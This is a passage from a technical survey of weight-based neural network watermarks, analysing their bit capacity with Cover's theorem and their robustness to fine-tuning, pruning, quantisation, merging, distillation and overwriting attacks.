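The effect on accuracy is less clear. Without a watermark, the network had a test error of 8.04%. The worst of twelve results was 8.93%, with 2,048 bits in the middle layer, and the best was 7.75%, with the same number of bits in the largest layer.

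### Why the limit is close to 2M

A theorem in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) explains the pattern. The paper studies when a flat surface can separate two classes of points. In a watermark, the rows of the key matrix are the points, the bits are the classes and w determines the surface. Cover and Efron state the result in a form that applies directly to watermarks, giving the exact number of the 2^T possible choices of T signs for which a solution exists. They trace the underlying geometric result to Jakob Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.

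Every possible carrier vector is a point in a space with M dimensions. Each row of X defines a plane through the origin, and the row's bit is 1 on one side of the plane and 0 on the other. The T planes cut the space into regions, and all the vectors in a region give the same string. The layer can therefore hold as many different strings as there are regions.

When M is 2, the planes are lines through a point, and T lines make 2T wedges, so two numbers can hold all four 2-bit strings, but only six of the eight 3-bit strings and eight of the sixteen 4-bit strings.

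For larger M, suppose the owner adds one more row to a key with T rows. The new plane splits every region that it passes through. To count those regions, look only at the new plane, which has M − 1 dimensions and which the old planes cut into C(T, M − 1) pieces. This gives

$$C(T+1,M)=C(T,M)+C(T,M-1)$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, reaches the same rule by counting separable classes, and applies it repeatedly to get the total:

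$$C(T,M)=2\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\binom{T-1}{i}$$

The formula requires that any M or fewer rows be linearly independent, which is practically certain for a normally distributed random key. A direct key doesn't meet this condition once two bits share a number, because those bits are always equal. It can therefore hold an arbitrary string of at most M bits.

Dividing the number of strings that fit by 2^T gives the share that fit. With a random key, each row of the key is as likely as its negative, so this share is also the chance that any particular string fits, including the all-ones string used in the KDDI tests.

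$$P(T,M)=\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\binom{T-1}{i}$$

This equals the chance of getting at most M − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At T = 2M it is exactly one half, and Cover calls this point the "natural separating capacity". The chance drops quickly around this point, from 99% at about 1,075 bits to 1% at about 1,235 when M = 576.

The KDDI papers don't mention the theorem, so the chances in the next table come from putting each experiment's T and M into the formula. The results at 2.08M come from *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, in which Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) ran the KDDI method alongside their own.

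| M | Bits (T) | T/M | Chance that some w fits | Measured BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 1.78 | 99.997% | 0 |
| 576 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 8% | 15.7% |
| 576 | 2,048 | 3.56 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 28% |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 1.78 | over 99.9999% | 0 |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 2.08 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,152 | 4,096 | 3.56 | 1 in 10¹⁷⁸ | 26% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 1.78 | over 99.9999% | 0 |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 2.08 | 0.3% | 11.9% |

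The theorem fits all eight measurements. Training embedded the whole string whenever a suitable w was almost certain to exist, and failed to do so whenever one was unlikely to exist.

### What happens when a layer is too full?

Training left 28% of the bits wrong when 2,048 bits were embedded in 576 numbers. The theorem doesn't explain why so many bits go wrong at once, and a similar counting argument shows only that at least 2% must be wrong.

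The likely reason is that the embedding loss adds up a penalty for every projection that is on the wrong side of zero or too close to it, rather than counting wrong bits. When no w satisfies all the bits, training leaves many projections slightly on the wrong side. A least-squares fit, which is easier to analyse, behaves similarly and would get about 17% of the bits wrong at 2.08M and 27% at 3.56M, not far from the measured rates. For 4,096 bits in the smallest layer it would get 34% wrong, against a reported 29%, so the comparison is only rough.

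An overfull layer carries less information than one just below the limit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, argue that the number of embedded bits is a poor measure of capacity, because what matters is how much of the message a reader can recover. For T bits with a bit error rate of ε, they give the limit

$$T\,(1-H(\varepsilon)),\qquad H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

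By this formula, the 2,048 bits in the smallest layer carry only about 290 bits of information, and the 1,200 bits carry about 450. The 1,024 bits that were read without error carry the full 1,024. Any bits an owner adds for error correction therefore count toward the limit too.

The formula is exact if errors in different bits are independent. Li, Zhao and colleagues present it as an upper bound in every case, but it can be too low when errors occur together. Suppose damage flips either every bit or none, with equal probability. The average error rate is one half, so the formula gives zero, but a reader who knows the original value of one bit can tell whether to flip the rest back.

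One definition of capacity is the information that survives the worst attack that lowers the model's performance by no more than a chosen amount. To estimate it, researchers assume an attacker who knows the key and uses it to embed a different message, and they measure the bit error rate as performance falls. The best length for the embedded string is the shortest one with enough redundancy that the attacker can't erase the message without ruining the model.

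Li, Zhao and colleagues also propose reading a damaged model many times, adding fresh random noise to its weights each time, and taking a majority vote on each bit. With the KDDI reading rule, this doesn't improve accuracy by itself. Symmetric noise leaves each projection more likely to stay on its side of the threshold than to cross it, so with enough readings the vote returns the same bit as a single reading without noise, even if that bit is wrong.

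### Does training always reach the limit?

Li, Tondi and Barni also tried the KDDI method on two other image classifiers, using layers with M = 576. In ResNet-50, 12.9% of 1,000 bits were wrong, and in ResNet-34, 13.1% of 1,024 were wrong. By the formula, the chance that no suitable w existed was less than one in a million for ResNet-50 and about 3 in 100,000 for ResNet-34, so training almost certainly missed a solution in both cases. Both networks held 512 bits without error, and a third classifier, VGG16, held 4,096 bits in a layer with M = 2,304.

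The training settings may explain the difference. The KDDI researchers started with a step size of 0.1, whereas the two ResNets started at 0.001 and trained for fewer passes through the data. The steepness of the sigmoid also matters. In the wide residual network, with an initial step size of 0.01, the KDDI method had an error rate of 7.3% on 1,024 bits at the original steepness of 1 and no errors at a steepness of 10. Li, Tondi and Barni then used a steepness of 10 for their comparisons.

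2M is an upper limit, and an owner can't count on reaching it in a new network. The only way to know whether a network has reached it is to read the mark back after training.

### Dither modulation

Li, Tondi and Barni got past 2M by changing how a projection becomes a bit. Their scheme is ST-DM, which the earlier comparison of extractors described as a pattern of alternating stripes. It adapts dither modulation, a method from image watermarking that stores a bit in a number by using two interleaved grids. The points for 0 are the multiples of a step Δ, and the points for 1 lie halfway between them:

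$$U_0=\{k\Delta\},\qquad U_1=\{k\Delta+\Delta/2\},\qquad k=\ldots,-1,0,1,\ldots$$

The owner writes a bit by moving the number to the nearest point on the grid for that bit's value. The verifier reads the bit by finding the nearest point on either grid and checking which grid that point belongs to.

Suppose Δ is 0.6, so the points for 0 include 0.6 and 1.2, and the points for 1 include 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. To store a 0 in the number 1.0, the owner moves it to 1.2. If later changes reduce it to 1.1, the nearest point is still 1.2 and the bit reads as 0. If they reduce it to 1.0, the nearest point is 0.9 and the bit reads as 1, which is wrong.

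The "spread transform" applies this rule to a projection of w instead of a single number, so each bit depends on the whole carrier vector. In an image, the owner could move the projection to the right grid point by changing the pixels along the key row. Changing a finished network's weights this way could harm it in the same way as the direct edits that Nagai and colleagues tried, so ST-DM moves the projection through training instead.

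Training again needs a smooth substitute for the reading rule, which jumps between 0 and 1. Li, Tondi and Barni use a smooth wave:

$$\theta(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\sin(\beta z)}}$$

This is the KDDI sigmoid with α sin(βz) in place of z. A value above 0.5 reads as 1. The number β sets the width of the stripes, which is π/β, and α sets how sharp their edges are. The centres of the stripes act as the grid points, shifted by a quarter of a step from the grids above. The embedding loss is still the cross-entropy, and its gradient becomes

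$$\nabla E_R(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(\theta(z_j)-b_j\big)\,\alpha\beta\cos(\beta z_j)\,X_j$$

Unlike the KDDI loss, this loss stops moving a projection once it reaches the centre of a stripe, because the cosine is zero there.

The stripes can be too wide or too narrow. With 1,024 bits in the smallest layer and α at 10, a β of 5 left 3% of the bits wrong and a β of 10 left none. With β at 30, where the stripes are only about 0.1 wide, nearly half were wrong, perhaps because single training steps carried projections across whole stripes. Li, Tondi and Barni chose 10 for both α and β.

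With these settings, they read 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits without error from the same three layers, just past 2M in each case. When they marked all three layers at once with a total of 8,400 bits, ST-DM again made no errors, whereas the KDDI method misread 13.1% of them. The network's test error was 8.19% with ST-DM, 9.75% with the KDDI method and 8.73% without a watermark.

Li and colleagues report in their survey that ST-DM also makes errors, misreading 5% of 2,048 bits in the smallest layer and 14% of 4,096 bits in the middle one. In both cases the number of bits is 3.56 times M, and at that ratio the KDDI method misreads more than a quarter of them.

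#### Why Cover's theorem doesn't apply

Cover's theorem counts the regions made by one plane per bit. In ST-DM, each bit has a series of parallel planes, one at every edge between stripes. This creates many more regions, and the same string can appear in several of them.

A carrier vector with a single number, w, shows the difference. If it has to hold two bits and the rows of the key are 1 and 1.5, both projections have the same sign as w, so only the strings 11 and 00 are possible under the KDDI rule. With stripes of width 1 instead, a bit is 1 if its projection lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and 0 if it lies between 1 and 2.

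| w | Projections | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 00 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.25 | 01 |

One number can now hold any 2-bit string. It could hold more if the stripes were narrow enough and the range for w wide enough, but it would be harder to train w into the right stripes, and small changes to w would damage the mark.

Uchida and colleagues suggested replacing the single-layer reader with a multi-layer neural network as another way around the limit. RIGA's learned extractor is one such network.

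### Fixing the weights before training

The KDDI method averages 36,864 weights into 576 numbers before storing any bits. *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2022) skips the averaging and stores the bits in individual weights, which leaves room for far more bits.

Each bit gets its own group of S weights at secret positions. The owner draws S random values for the group, keeps their signs for a 1 or reverses them all for a 0, and writes them into the network before training starts. Training then adjusts only the other weights. To read the bit, the verifier multiplies each marked weight by its original random value, adds up the products and checks the sign of the sum.

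In an unaltered network, the total is the sum of the squared random values, with a plus sign for a 1 and a minus sign for a 0, so every bit is read correctly whatever the payload. The limit is how many frozen weights the network can tolerate.

#### How the owner chooses the values

Large values survive later changes better, but they must not stand out from the other weights. Tondi and colleagues measure how far the distribution f of the marked weights is from the distribution g of the others by the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is zero when the two are identical:

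$$D(f\,\|\,g)=\int f(v)\log\frac{f(v)}{g(v)}\,dv$$

In their networks, the ordinary weights roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially:

$$g(v)=\frac{1}{2s}e^{-|v|/s}$$

Here s is the average size of an ordinary weight, ignoring its sign. If γ is the average size that the owner wants for the marked weights, substituting g into the distance gives

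$$D(f\,\|\,g)=-h(f)+\log(2s)+\frac{\gamma}{s},\qquad h(f)=-\int f(v)\log f(v)\,dv$$

Only h(f), the entropy of the marked weights, depends on the shape of f. The best f is therefore the distribution with the highest entropy for an average size of γ, which is another Laplace distribution with γ in place of s. The remaining distance is log(s/γ) + γ/s − 1. It is zero when γ equals s and about 0.31 when γ is twice s, the strongest setting that Tondi and colleagues considered.

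#### Payloads

Researchers embedded watermarks of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 bits in two image classifiers. XceptionNet's task was to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, and DenseNet169's was to recognise traffic signs.

| Host | Bits | Weights per bit (S) | Share of each marked layer | Test error, marked | Test error, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 256 | 18 | 17–25% | 0.6% | 0.55% |
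| XceptionNet | 1,024 | 12 | 44–66% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| XceptionNet | 1,024 | 18 | 33–70% | 4.4% | 0.55% |
| XceptionNet | 2,048 | 6 | 22–47% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| DenseNet169 | 2,048 | 40 | 13–22% | 5.03% | 6.12% |

The share of a layer that the bits occupy matters more here than the number of bits. XceptionNet performed much worse with 1,024 bits than with 2,048 when each of the 1,024 used three times as many weights. DenseNet169 has much larger layers, so it could hold 2,048 bits, using 40 weights for each, with no loss of accuracy. Tondi and colleagues left the search for a maximum payload to future work.

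They also tried the KDDI method on a smaller network, DenseNet-40, and found error rates above 10% at large payloads, before anyone had altered the network.

### Payloads in 2025 and 2026

Recent schemes were mostly designed to make marks more secure or easier to embed, and their payloads are modest. Yao and colleagues used 256 bits for all four schemes in their 2025 comparison. Their own scheme, NeuralMark, sacrifices much of the layer's capacity to gain secrecy. Each round of its filter discards about half of the layer's weights, so only about a sixteenth remain to carry the mark after the usual four rounds.

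*MeMark*, the 2026 scheme for spiking networks, stores bits in the charge that neurons have built up at chosen moments. It recovered every payload tested, from 8 to 128 bits. Bits can interfere with each other when their carriers are related. For two nearby moments in the same neuron, the average watermark loss was 0.0033 when both bits had the same value and 0.0186 when they had opposite values.

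*LineageMark* (2026) has the largest recent payload, with all 512 bits of a test watermark read from a language model. In a separate test, 12 users marked the same model in turn, and all 12 watermarks stayed fully readable. *LineageMark* draws its carriers from many weight matrices, so the size of any one layer doesn't limit the payload.

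## Does the watermark survive fine-tuning, pruning and distillation?

A KDDI watermark firmly embedded during training usually survives fine-tuning and pruning done for ordinary reasons, but none of it survives distillation into a new network.

### What does it take to flip a bit?

Suppose further training changes the carrier vector from w to w + δ. The projection for bit j becomes

$$z_j'=z_j+\sum_{i=1}^{M}X_{ji}\delta_i$$

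The bit flips only if the added term has the opposite sign to $z_j$ and is larger in magnitude, so the size of $z_j$ after embedding is the bit's margin. A change to w at right angles to row j does not flip the bit, even if the change is large.

Ordinary users don't know the key, so their changes should have no particular relation to its rows. With a normally distributed random key, the added term then behaves like a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of δ. In the main KDDI experiment, the typical projection was about 7.6 and w had a length of about 7. If every projection were 7.6, changes of different lengths would have these effects:

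| Length of δ | Chance that a bit flips | Expected errors in 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 7 |
| 7 | 14% | 36 |

So w would have to move by more than 40% of its own length before even one or two bits went wrong.

Averaging the filters also protects the watermark. If the 64 weights behind one number in w change independently, their changes mostly cancel, and the average moves only about an eighth as far as a typical weight. The usual penalty on large weights shrinks all the numbers in w in proportion, which reduces the margins but can't change a sign by itself.

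### Fine-tuning

Nagai and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network and then trained it again without the embedding loss, once on the same images and once on new ones. Every bit survived both times. The projections in the table assume, as before, that the reported losses are averages per bit.

| First and second training | Embedding loss before and after | Typical projection before and after | Bit error rate after |
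|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 again | 0.000476 → 0.000866 | 7.6 → 7.1 | 0 |
| Caltech-101, then CIFAR-10 | 0.00596 → 0.0156 | 5.1 → 4.2 | 0 |

The Caltech-101 network had smaller margins from the start. Nagai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the Caltech pictures, which they had shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Shorter training may also have contributed. With 30 training pictures per category, 200 passes come to fewer than 10,000 steps, compared with about 156,000 for CIFAR-10.

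Li and colleagues also found no errors after 20 more epochs of training on CIFAR-10, even with 4,096 bits in the largest layer. This was probably an easy test, though. ST-DM watermarks survived the same fine-tuning without errors, even though an ST-DM projection is never more than 0.16 from a stripe for the wrong bit. So w is unlikely to have moved by more than about 0.05, unless the changes happened to be nearly orthogonal to the key's rows.

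#### The 2025 re-tests

Yao and colleagues ran harder tests on KDDI's 2017 watermark. They marked two image classifiers, replaced the final classification layer and trained each network for 100 passes on a new dataset. They let all the weights change in one set of tests, and only those in the marked layer and the new classification layer in the other. The table gives the detection rates for the KDDI watermark.

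| Original and new dataset | AlexNet, all layers | ResNet-18, all layers | AlexNet, two layers | ResNet-18, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 91.01% | 85.93% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 92.18% | 97.26% | 74.21% | 70.31% |
| Caltech-256 to Caltech-101 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech-101 to Caltech-256 | 98.43% | 99.60% | 96.09% | 93.36% |

NeuralMark, their own scheme, kept 100% of its bits in all sixteen tests.

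When fine-tuning could change all the layers, the KDDI watermark lost bits only if the new task had more classes than the old one. Such a task probably requires larger changes to the weights, because the network has to learn finer distinctions. The watermark lost more bits when most layers were frozen, presumably because the marked layer then had to change more to make up for the frozen ones.

An ordinary user has little reason to freeze the other layers like this. On CIFAR-100, the marked ResNet-18 reached 49.97% accuracy, compared with 72.49% when all its layers could change. Its watermark was the worst damaged in the table but still matched 180 of 256 bits (70.3%). An unmarked network would match that many about once in 30 billion attempts, though the result falls short of Yao and colleagues' 88.28% boundary.

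#### How does pooling help?

NeuralMark selects weights with its hashed filter, then averages them in groups (average pooling) before reading the bits. As with the KDDI scheme's averaging over filters, independent changes mostly cancel, while a shift that embedding gave the whole group keeps its full size.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of pooling by removing it. When they fine-tuned ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.001 or 0.005, both versions kept every watermark bit. At 0.01, the detection rate was 96.87% with pooling and 81.64% without it. Pooling therefore helps most when the step size is large. It can't fully explain why NeuralMark did better than the KDDI scheme, because that scheme also averages weights. The experiments don't separate the other causes.

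#### When the margins are small

Tondi and colleagues got much worse results for the KDDI scheme on DenseNet-40. They fine-tuned it for ten passes on 70% of its original data and, in a separate test, retrained it for a different task. These are the bit error rates for 256-bit watermarks:

| Original task | After embedding | After fine-tuning | After retraining for the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
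| CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Traffic signs | 6.6% | 24.2% | 45.3% |

In the worst case, only 140 of the 256 bits still matched, which chance alone would produce about once in 13 attempts.

Small margins probably explain these results. Some bits were wrong before anyone altered the network, so embedding had not pushed every projection to the correct side of zero, and many of the correct bits were probably only just correct. An owner should check how far the projections are from zero before releasing a model, because a watermark can be fragile even when every bit reads correctly.

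ST-DM did even worse in this test. Its 256-bit watermarks had no errors at first, but fine-tuning left about half the bits wrong. Its narrow stripes could explain this if the weights moved more than in the gentler test.

Tondi and colleagues' own scheme controls the margin directly by fixing S weights per bit before training, though anyone who retrains the finished model can still change those weights. A bit's margin grows in proportion to S, while the combined effect of independent changes to the weights grows only with the square root of S. Quadrupling S therefore lets the watermark withstand changes about twice as large.

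The results for 256 bits in XceptionNet follow this pattern:

| Weights per bit (S) | Bit error rate after fine-tuning | Bit error rate after retraining to tell cats from horses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 16.79% |
| 3 | 0 | 4.69% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.17% |
| 18, over two layers | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the 12 weights by 1.5 also removed the last errors. DenseNet169 has much smaller weights, which change sign more easily, and it generally needed 25 to 40 weights per bit.

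### Pruning

Nagai and colleagues tested pruning by setting the smallest of the marked layer's 36,864 weights to zero. The 256-bit watermark lost no bits after they removed 65% of the weights, and only 2 after they removed 80%. For comparison, they cite earlier work that pruned between 16% and 65% of the weights in AlexNet's convolutional layers and between 42% and 78% in VGGNet's.

Removing small weights has little effect on the watermark because setting a weight W to zero changes one number in w by only W/64, and changes each projection by that amount times an entry of the key. If the layer's weights follow a Laplace distribution, as they roughly did in the networks of Tondi and colleagues, the smallest 65% account for only 9% of the sum of the squared weights, compared with 65% for a random selection of the same size. Consistent with this, Nagai and colleagues found that the embedding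 loss rose faster when they removed weights at random or started with the largest than when they started with the smallest.

Random pruning also makes the network less accurate. When Li and colleagues removed a random 10% of the weights in the smallest of the three KDDI layers, every watermark bit survived, but the test error rose from 7.97% to 10.23%.

Yao and colleagues pruned at random too, and found that the 2017 scheme resisted it strongly. GreedyMark was weaker, perhaps because it relies on a few important weights. In NeuralMark, pooling again made a large difference:

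| Share of the layer's weights removed | Detection rate without pooling | Detection rate with pooling | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90.62% | 100% | 69.86% |
| 60% | 78.51% | 99.21% | 43.88% |
| 80% | 69.92% | 99.21% | 9.85% |

With pooling, the watermark outlasts the network's usefulness.

Engineers often retrain a pruned network to recover its accuracy, which also changes the remaining weights. The KDDI researchers tested pruning and fine-tuning separately, so their results don't show the combined effect. They also warned that changing a network's structure without changing its answers, for example by adding layers, could make the watermark undetectable, but they left this question open.

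### Quantisation and merging

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Nagai and colleagues didn't test it because they expected it to do less damage than pruning. The margins support this expectation. If the largest weight in the KDDI layer were 2 and the rounding errors were independent, rounding to 8 bits would change a typical projection by about 0.01, and rounding to 4 bits by about 0.2, compared with a margin of 7.6.

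Tondi and colleagues' fixed-weight watermark lost no bits even at 4-bit precision, although the networks' test errors had already risen to around 50% or more at 8-bit precision. In a test on a language model, *LineageMark* kept every bit of its four 32-bit watermarks at 8-bit precision and at least 29 bits of each at 4-bit precision.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging, to give one model the abilities of both without further training. As with colluding customers' copies, averaging the weights also averages the projections. If the second model has a share α, the result is

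$$z_j^{\text{merged}}=(1-\alpha)\,z_j^{\text{marked}}+\alpha\,z_j^{\text{other}}$$

Merging the marked network equally with an unmarked one would reduce a KDDI projection of 7.6 to 3.8, and the unmarked network would typically add or subtract about 1, so hardly any bits would flip. If the other network had an equally strong watermark under a different key, about 14% of the bits would be wrong, far below the 50% expected by chance.

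The tests of merging concern language models, and the results depend on how the watermark works:

- *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) found that merging can effectively undermine a watermark based on weight quantisation, while a fingerprint that the owner had trained into the model's responses remained.
- *SEAL* (2025) presents a watermark that owners can read with or without access to the model's internals. Merging was the hardest of the changes tested, but the bit error rate never exceeded 0.95% with access or 4.10% without it.
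- *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tested GaussMark, which alters the weights but relies on the model's text for detection. An equal merger reduced the detection rate from about 89% to 34%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

GaussMark's result doesn't show that a verifier who inspects the weights would lose a KDDI watermark, because the two methods look for different evidence.

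### Distillation

Nagai and colleagues also trained a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the marked network's predictions on CIFAR-10. The new network was nearly as accurate, with a test error of 8.40% compared with 8.05%. But 54% of the watermark's bits were wrong, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The new network learns only from the old one's answers, which don't reveal the watermark, so a larger margin would not have helped. As the earlier example of shuffled filters showed, two networks can give exactly the same answers and still contain different bit strings. Distilling either one would give the same new network, so nobody could tell from it which string the original contained. The watermark can survive only if the new network starts from the marked weights, in which case the process is a form of fine-tuning.

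In 2018, Nagai and colleagues considered distillation a serious threat in theory but a minor one in practice, because it needs data very similar to the original training inputs. This was reasonable for image classifiers, because someone with 50,000 suitable labelled pictures could train a network without copying anyone's.

The argument is much weaker for language models, because anyone can write prompts and the model's replies supply the rest of the training data. A rival can do this through a query interface without obtaining the weights. OpenAI has accused Moonshot of distillation, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists distillation among the changes that ownership watermarks are now supposed to withstand. A watermark in the weights still helps against someone who downloads a published model and fine-tunes it, but it gives no protection against distillation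 through queries.

Black-box watermarks have a better chance of surviving distillation because they affect the model's answers. *ComMark* (2025) reports that its watermark survived when the copier used a different dataset, a different network design or both. But *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* describes tests on four datasets in which new models were trained on a marked model's predicted labels and did not pick up the watermark. The new models performed well at the original tasks, but their answers to the secret inputs matched the watermark no more often than chance. The training queries did not cover those inputs, so the new models never learned the prearranged answers.

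## Can an outsider find the watermark or write over it?

Someone without the key can often tell that a layer carries a KDDI watermark, and can make its bits unreadable by embedding a second mark or rearranging the network. The owner may still have evidence, because even when a message has too many errors to read, its bits can match the owner's original message far more often than chance would predict. A mark scrambled by rearrangement can sometimes be recovered in full.

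### Why does embedding spread the weights out?

At each training step, the embedding loss adds a little of every key row to the carrier vector w, or subtracts it, depending on the row's bit. With a random key, the sum of these changes looks like noise. It is unrelated to the variation the weights would have had anyway, so the two variances add, and the weights in a marked layer are more spread out than they would be without the mark.

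Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González calculated the size of the effect for SGD and a key with orthonormal rows. They assumed that the weights start close to zero, and they considered the embedding loss alone. For a layer with L filters, after k steps of size μ, their result is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_{\text{after}})\approx\mathrm{Var}(W_{\text{before}})+\left(\frac{\lambda k\mu}{2}\right)^2\frac{T}{ML^2}$$

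as long as λkμ is much smaller than L. The added variance is proportional to the number of bits T, and it also grows with the number of steps.

For FFDNet, an image-denoising network, the formula predicted that the weights would have a variance of 0.001193 after embedding, and the measured variance was 0.001192. The watermark contributed only about 0.00003 of that variance, so an outsider examining the individual weights would have seen their variance rise by less than 3%.

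But the outsider can average the filters too, since that takes no key. Although averaging protects the bits from random damage, it also makes them easier to notice. The marked layer had 96 filters. If the weights at each position vary independently from filter to filter, averaging cuts their variance by a factor of 96, to about 0.000012. The mark shifts all the filters by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce the 0.00003 it adds to the variance. The variance of w is then about three and a half times what it would be without the mark.

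The trace also gives away the length of the message. For the main KDDI layer, with 576 numbers in w and projections of 7.6, the earlier formula for the smallest change gives these estimates:

| Bits embedded | Typical distance of a number in w from zero |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.91 |

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) were the first to exploit this, in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that an outsider can detect a KDDI mark from the distribution of the weights, work out how many bits it has and use that information to overwrite it. They also showed analytically that the trace results from the embedding method, not from the particular networks they tested.

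Nagai and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that a random key does not significantly change the distribution of the weights. They had compared histograms of individual weights, where the effect is hardest to see, and said the question needed more work.

An outsider still needs to know what the unmarked layer would have looked like. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González point out that the network's other layers suggest the shape of the weight distribution but not necessarily its width, which can differ from layer to layer. A wider distribution than expected is therefore weak evidence of a mark, and a strange shape is much stronger evidence.

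To remedy the strange two-spiked shape that Adam produces, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González propose block-orthonormal projections, which still use Adam. Before each step, the training program multiplies the weights and their gradients by a secret orthonormal matrix. Adam takes its step on the resulting mixtures, and the program converts the result back into ordinary weights. The mixtures still move at nearly equal speeds, but the individual weights no longer move together.

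With orthonormal keys and a λ of 10, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler distance between the layer's distribution and the original one from 0.81 to 0.025. SGD gave 0.024. Hiding the layer also made the mark harder to damage. An attacker had to prune 82% of the weights to corrupt 2% of the bits. Pruning only the marked layer lowered the quality of the cleaned pictures from 32 decibels to about 25, but an attacker who didn't know which layer was marked and pruned all of them lowered it to below 18.

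### RIGA's hidden mark

In 2021, Wang and Kerschbaum introduced RIGA to defend against their own earlier attack. RIGA trains a second network, the detector, to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, and trains the host network so that the detector classifies its marked weights as unmarked. Generative adversarial networks use the same arrangement, with one network producing fake pictures and another trained to detect them.

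The detector D looks at the weights of the marked layer and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if it takes them for unmarked. It trains to increase

$$\log D(w_{\text{unmarked}})+\log\big(1-D(w_{\text{host}})\big)$$

while the host trains to reduce

$$E_0+\lambda_1E_R-\lambda_2\log D(w_{\text{host}})$$

The first two terms are the task loss and the embedding loss, as in the KDDI scheme. The third is large when the detector classifies the host as marked. Training alternates between the two networks, so whenever the detector finds a pattern that reveals the watermark, the host's loss starts to push that pattern out of the weights. Wang and Kerschbaum set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.1. They sort the weights before passing them to the detector, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

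To test the hiding, they trained new detectors on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks, then tried them on another 100 of each. They assumed that an outsider would know the training data, the network's design and which layer was marked. They tested RIGA, the KDDI scheme and DeepSigns, each with and without the hiding term, which can be added to all three. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the detectors were right more than 95% of the time without hiding. With it, they were rarely right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

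With 200 test networks, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a detector that really reached 60% would be picking up some sign of the watermark. RIGA makes the watermark much harder to detect but may not remove every trace of it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The detector needs examples of unmarked weights, which is one reason Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked networks for each host. That is feasible for a digit recogniser but impractical for a model that takes weeks to train once. An outsider has the same difficulty, since training 2,048 copies of such a model to build a detector is also impractical. Tondi and colleagues' way of hiding a mark needs less computation, because they fix the marked weights in advance and only have to estimate how the ordinary weights are distributed.

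#### What does the learned extractor add?

RIGA also replaces the key matrix with a small neural network. Wang and Kerschbaum tested it against an attacker who knew everything except this extractor and who embedded a second mark in the same layer. The second mark was 256 or 512 bits, or a logo either the same size as the original or twice as wide and high. The original 256-bit marks in all three host networks still had no errors. In the digit recogniser, the same attack removed a KDDI mark.

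Their explanation is that a random second matrix is likely to resemble the owner's in some bit positions, whereas a neural network is too complex for another to resemble it by accident. This is doubtful, because the rows of two independent random matrices are nearly orthogonal, so close resemblance is rare. DeepSigns also survived the attack, although it reads its bits with a matrix, as the KDDI scheme does. Wang and Kerschbaum suggest that its whole key, which includes secret inputs, is complex enough. That may be right, but then an owner doesn't need a learned extractor to resist this kind of overwriting.

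RIGA's mark also resisted other changes to the network well. Wang and Kerschbaum fine-tuned the digit recogniser with unusually large steps, and by the time more than 15% of the mark's bits were wrong, the network's accuracy had fallen to about 10%, no better than guessing. In two of the three hosts, the mark survived the removal of up to 99% of the weights.

The risk of false matches is less clear, because the coin-flip model assumes a key or message unrelated to the suspect network, and training shapes RIGA's extractor. Wang and Kerschbaum tested a difficult case in which two makers embed the same logo in networks of the same design, trained on the same data. One maker's extractor, applied to the other's network, produced an extremely blurred picture in which the logo was barely recognisable, if at all. This is reassuring, but one picture isn't enough to estimate a false-match rate.

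### Writing a second mark over the first

Overwriting needs no special skill, because the attacker simply runs the embedding procedure again with a new key. Nagai and colleagues tried it on their own scheme. They embedded 256 bits in each of three layers, then trained the network again on CIFAR-10 while embedding a second mark in the same layer. These are the bit error rates that they found with the original key:

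| Length of second mark | M = 576 | M = 1,152 | M = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 0.309 | 0.086 | 0.004 |
| 512 bits | 0.410 | 0.238 | 0.066 |
| 1,024 bits | 0.511 | 0.429 | 0.199 |
| 2,048 bits | 0.527 | 0.507 | 0.355 |
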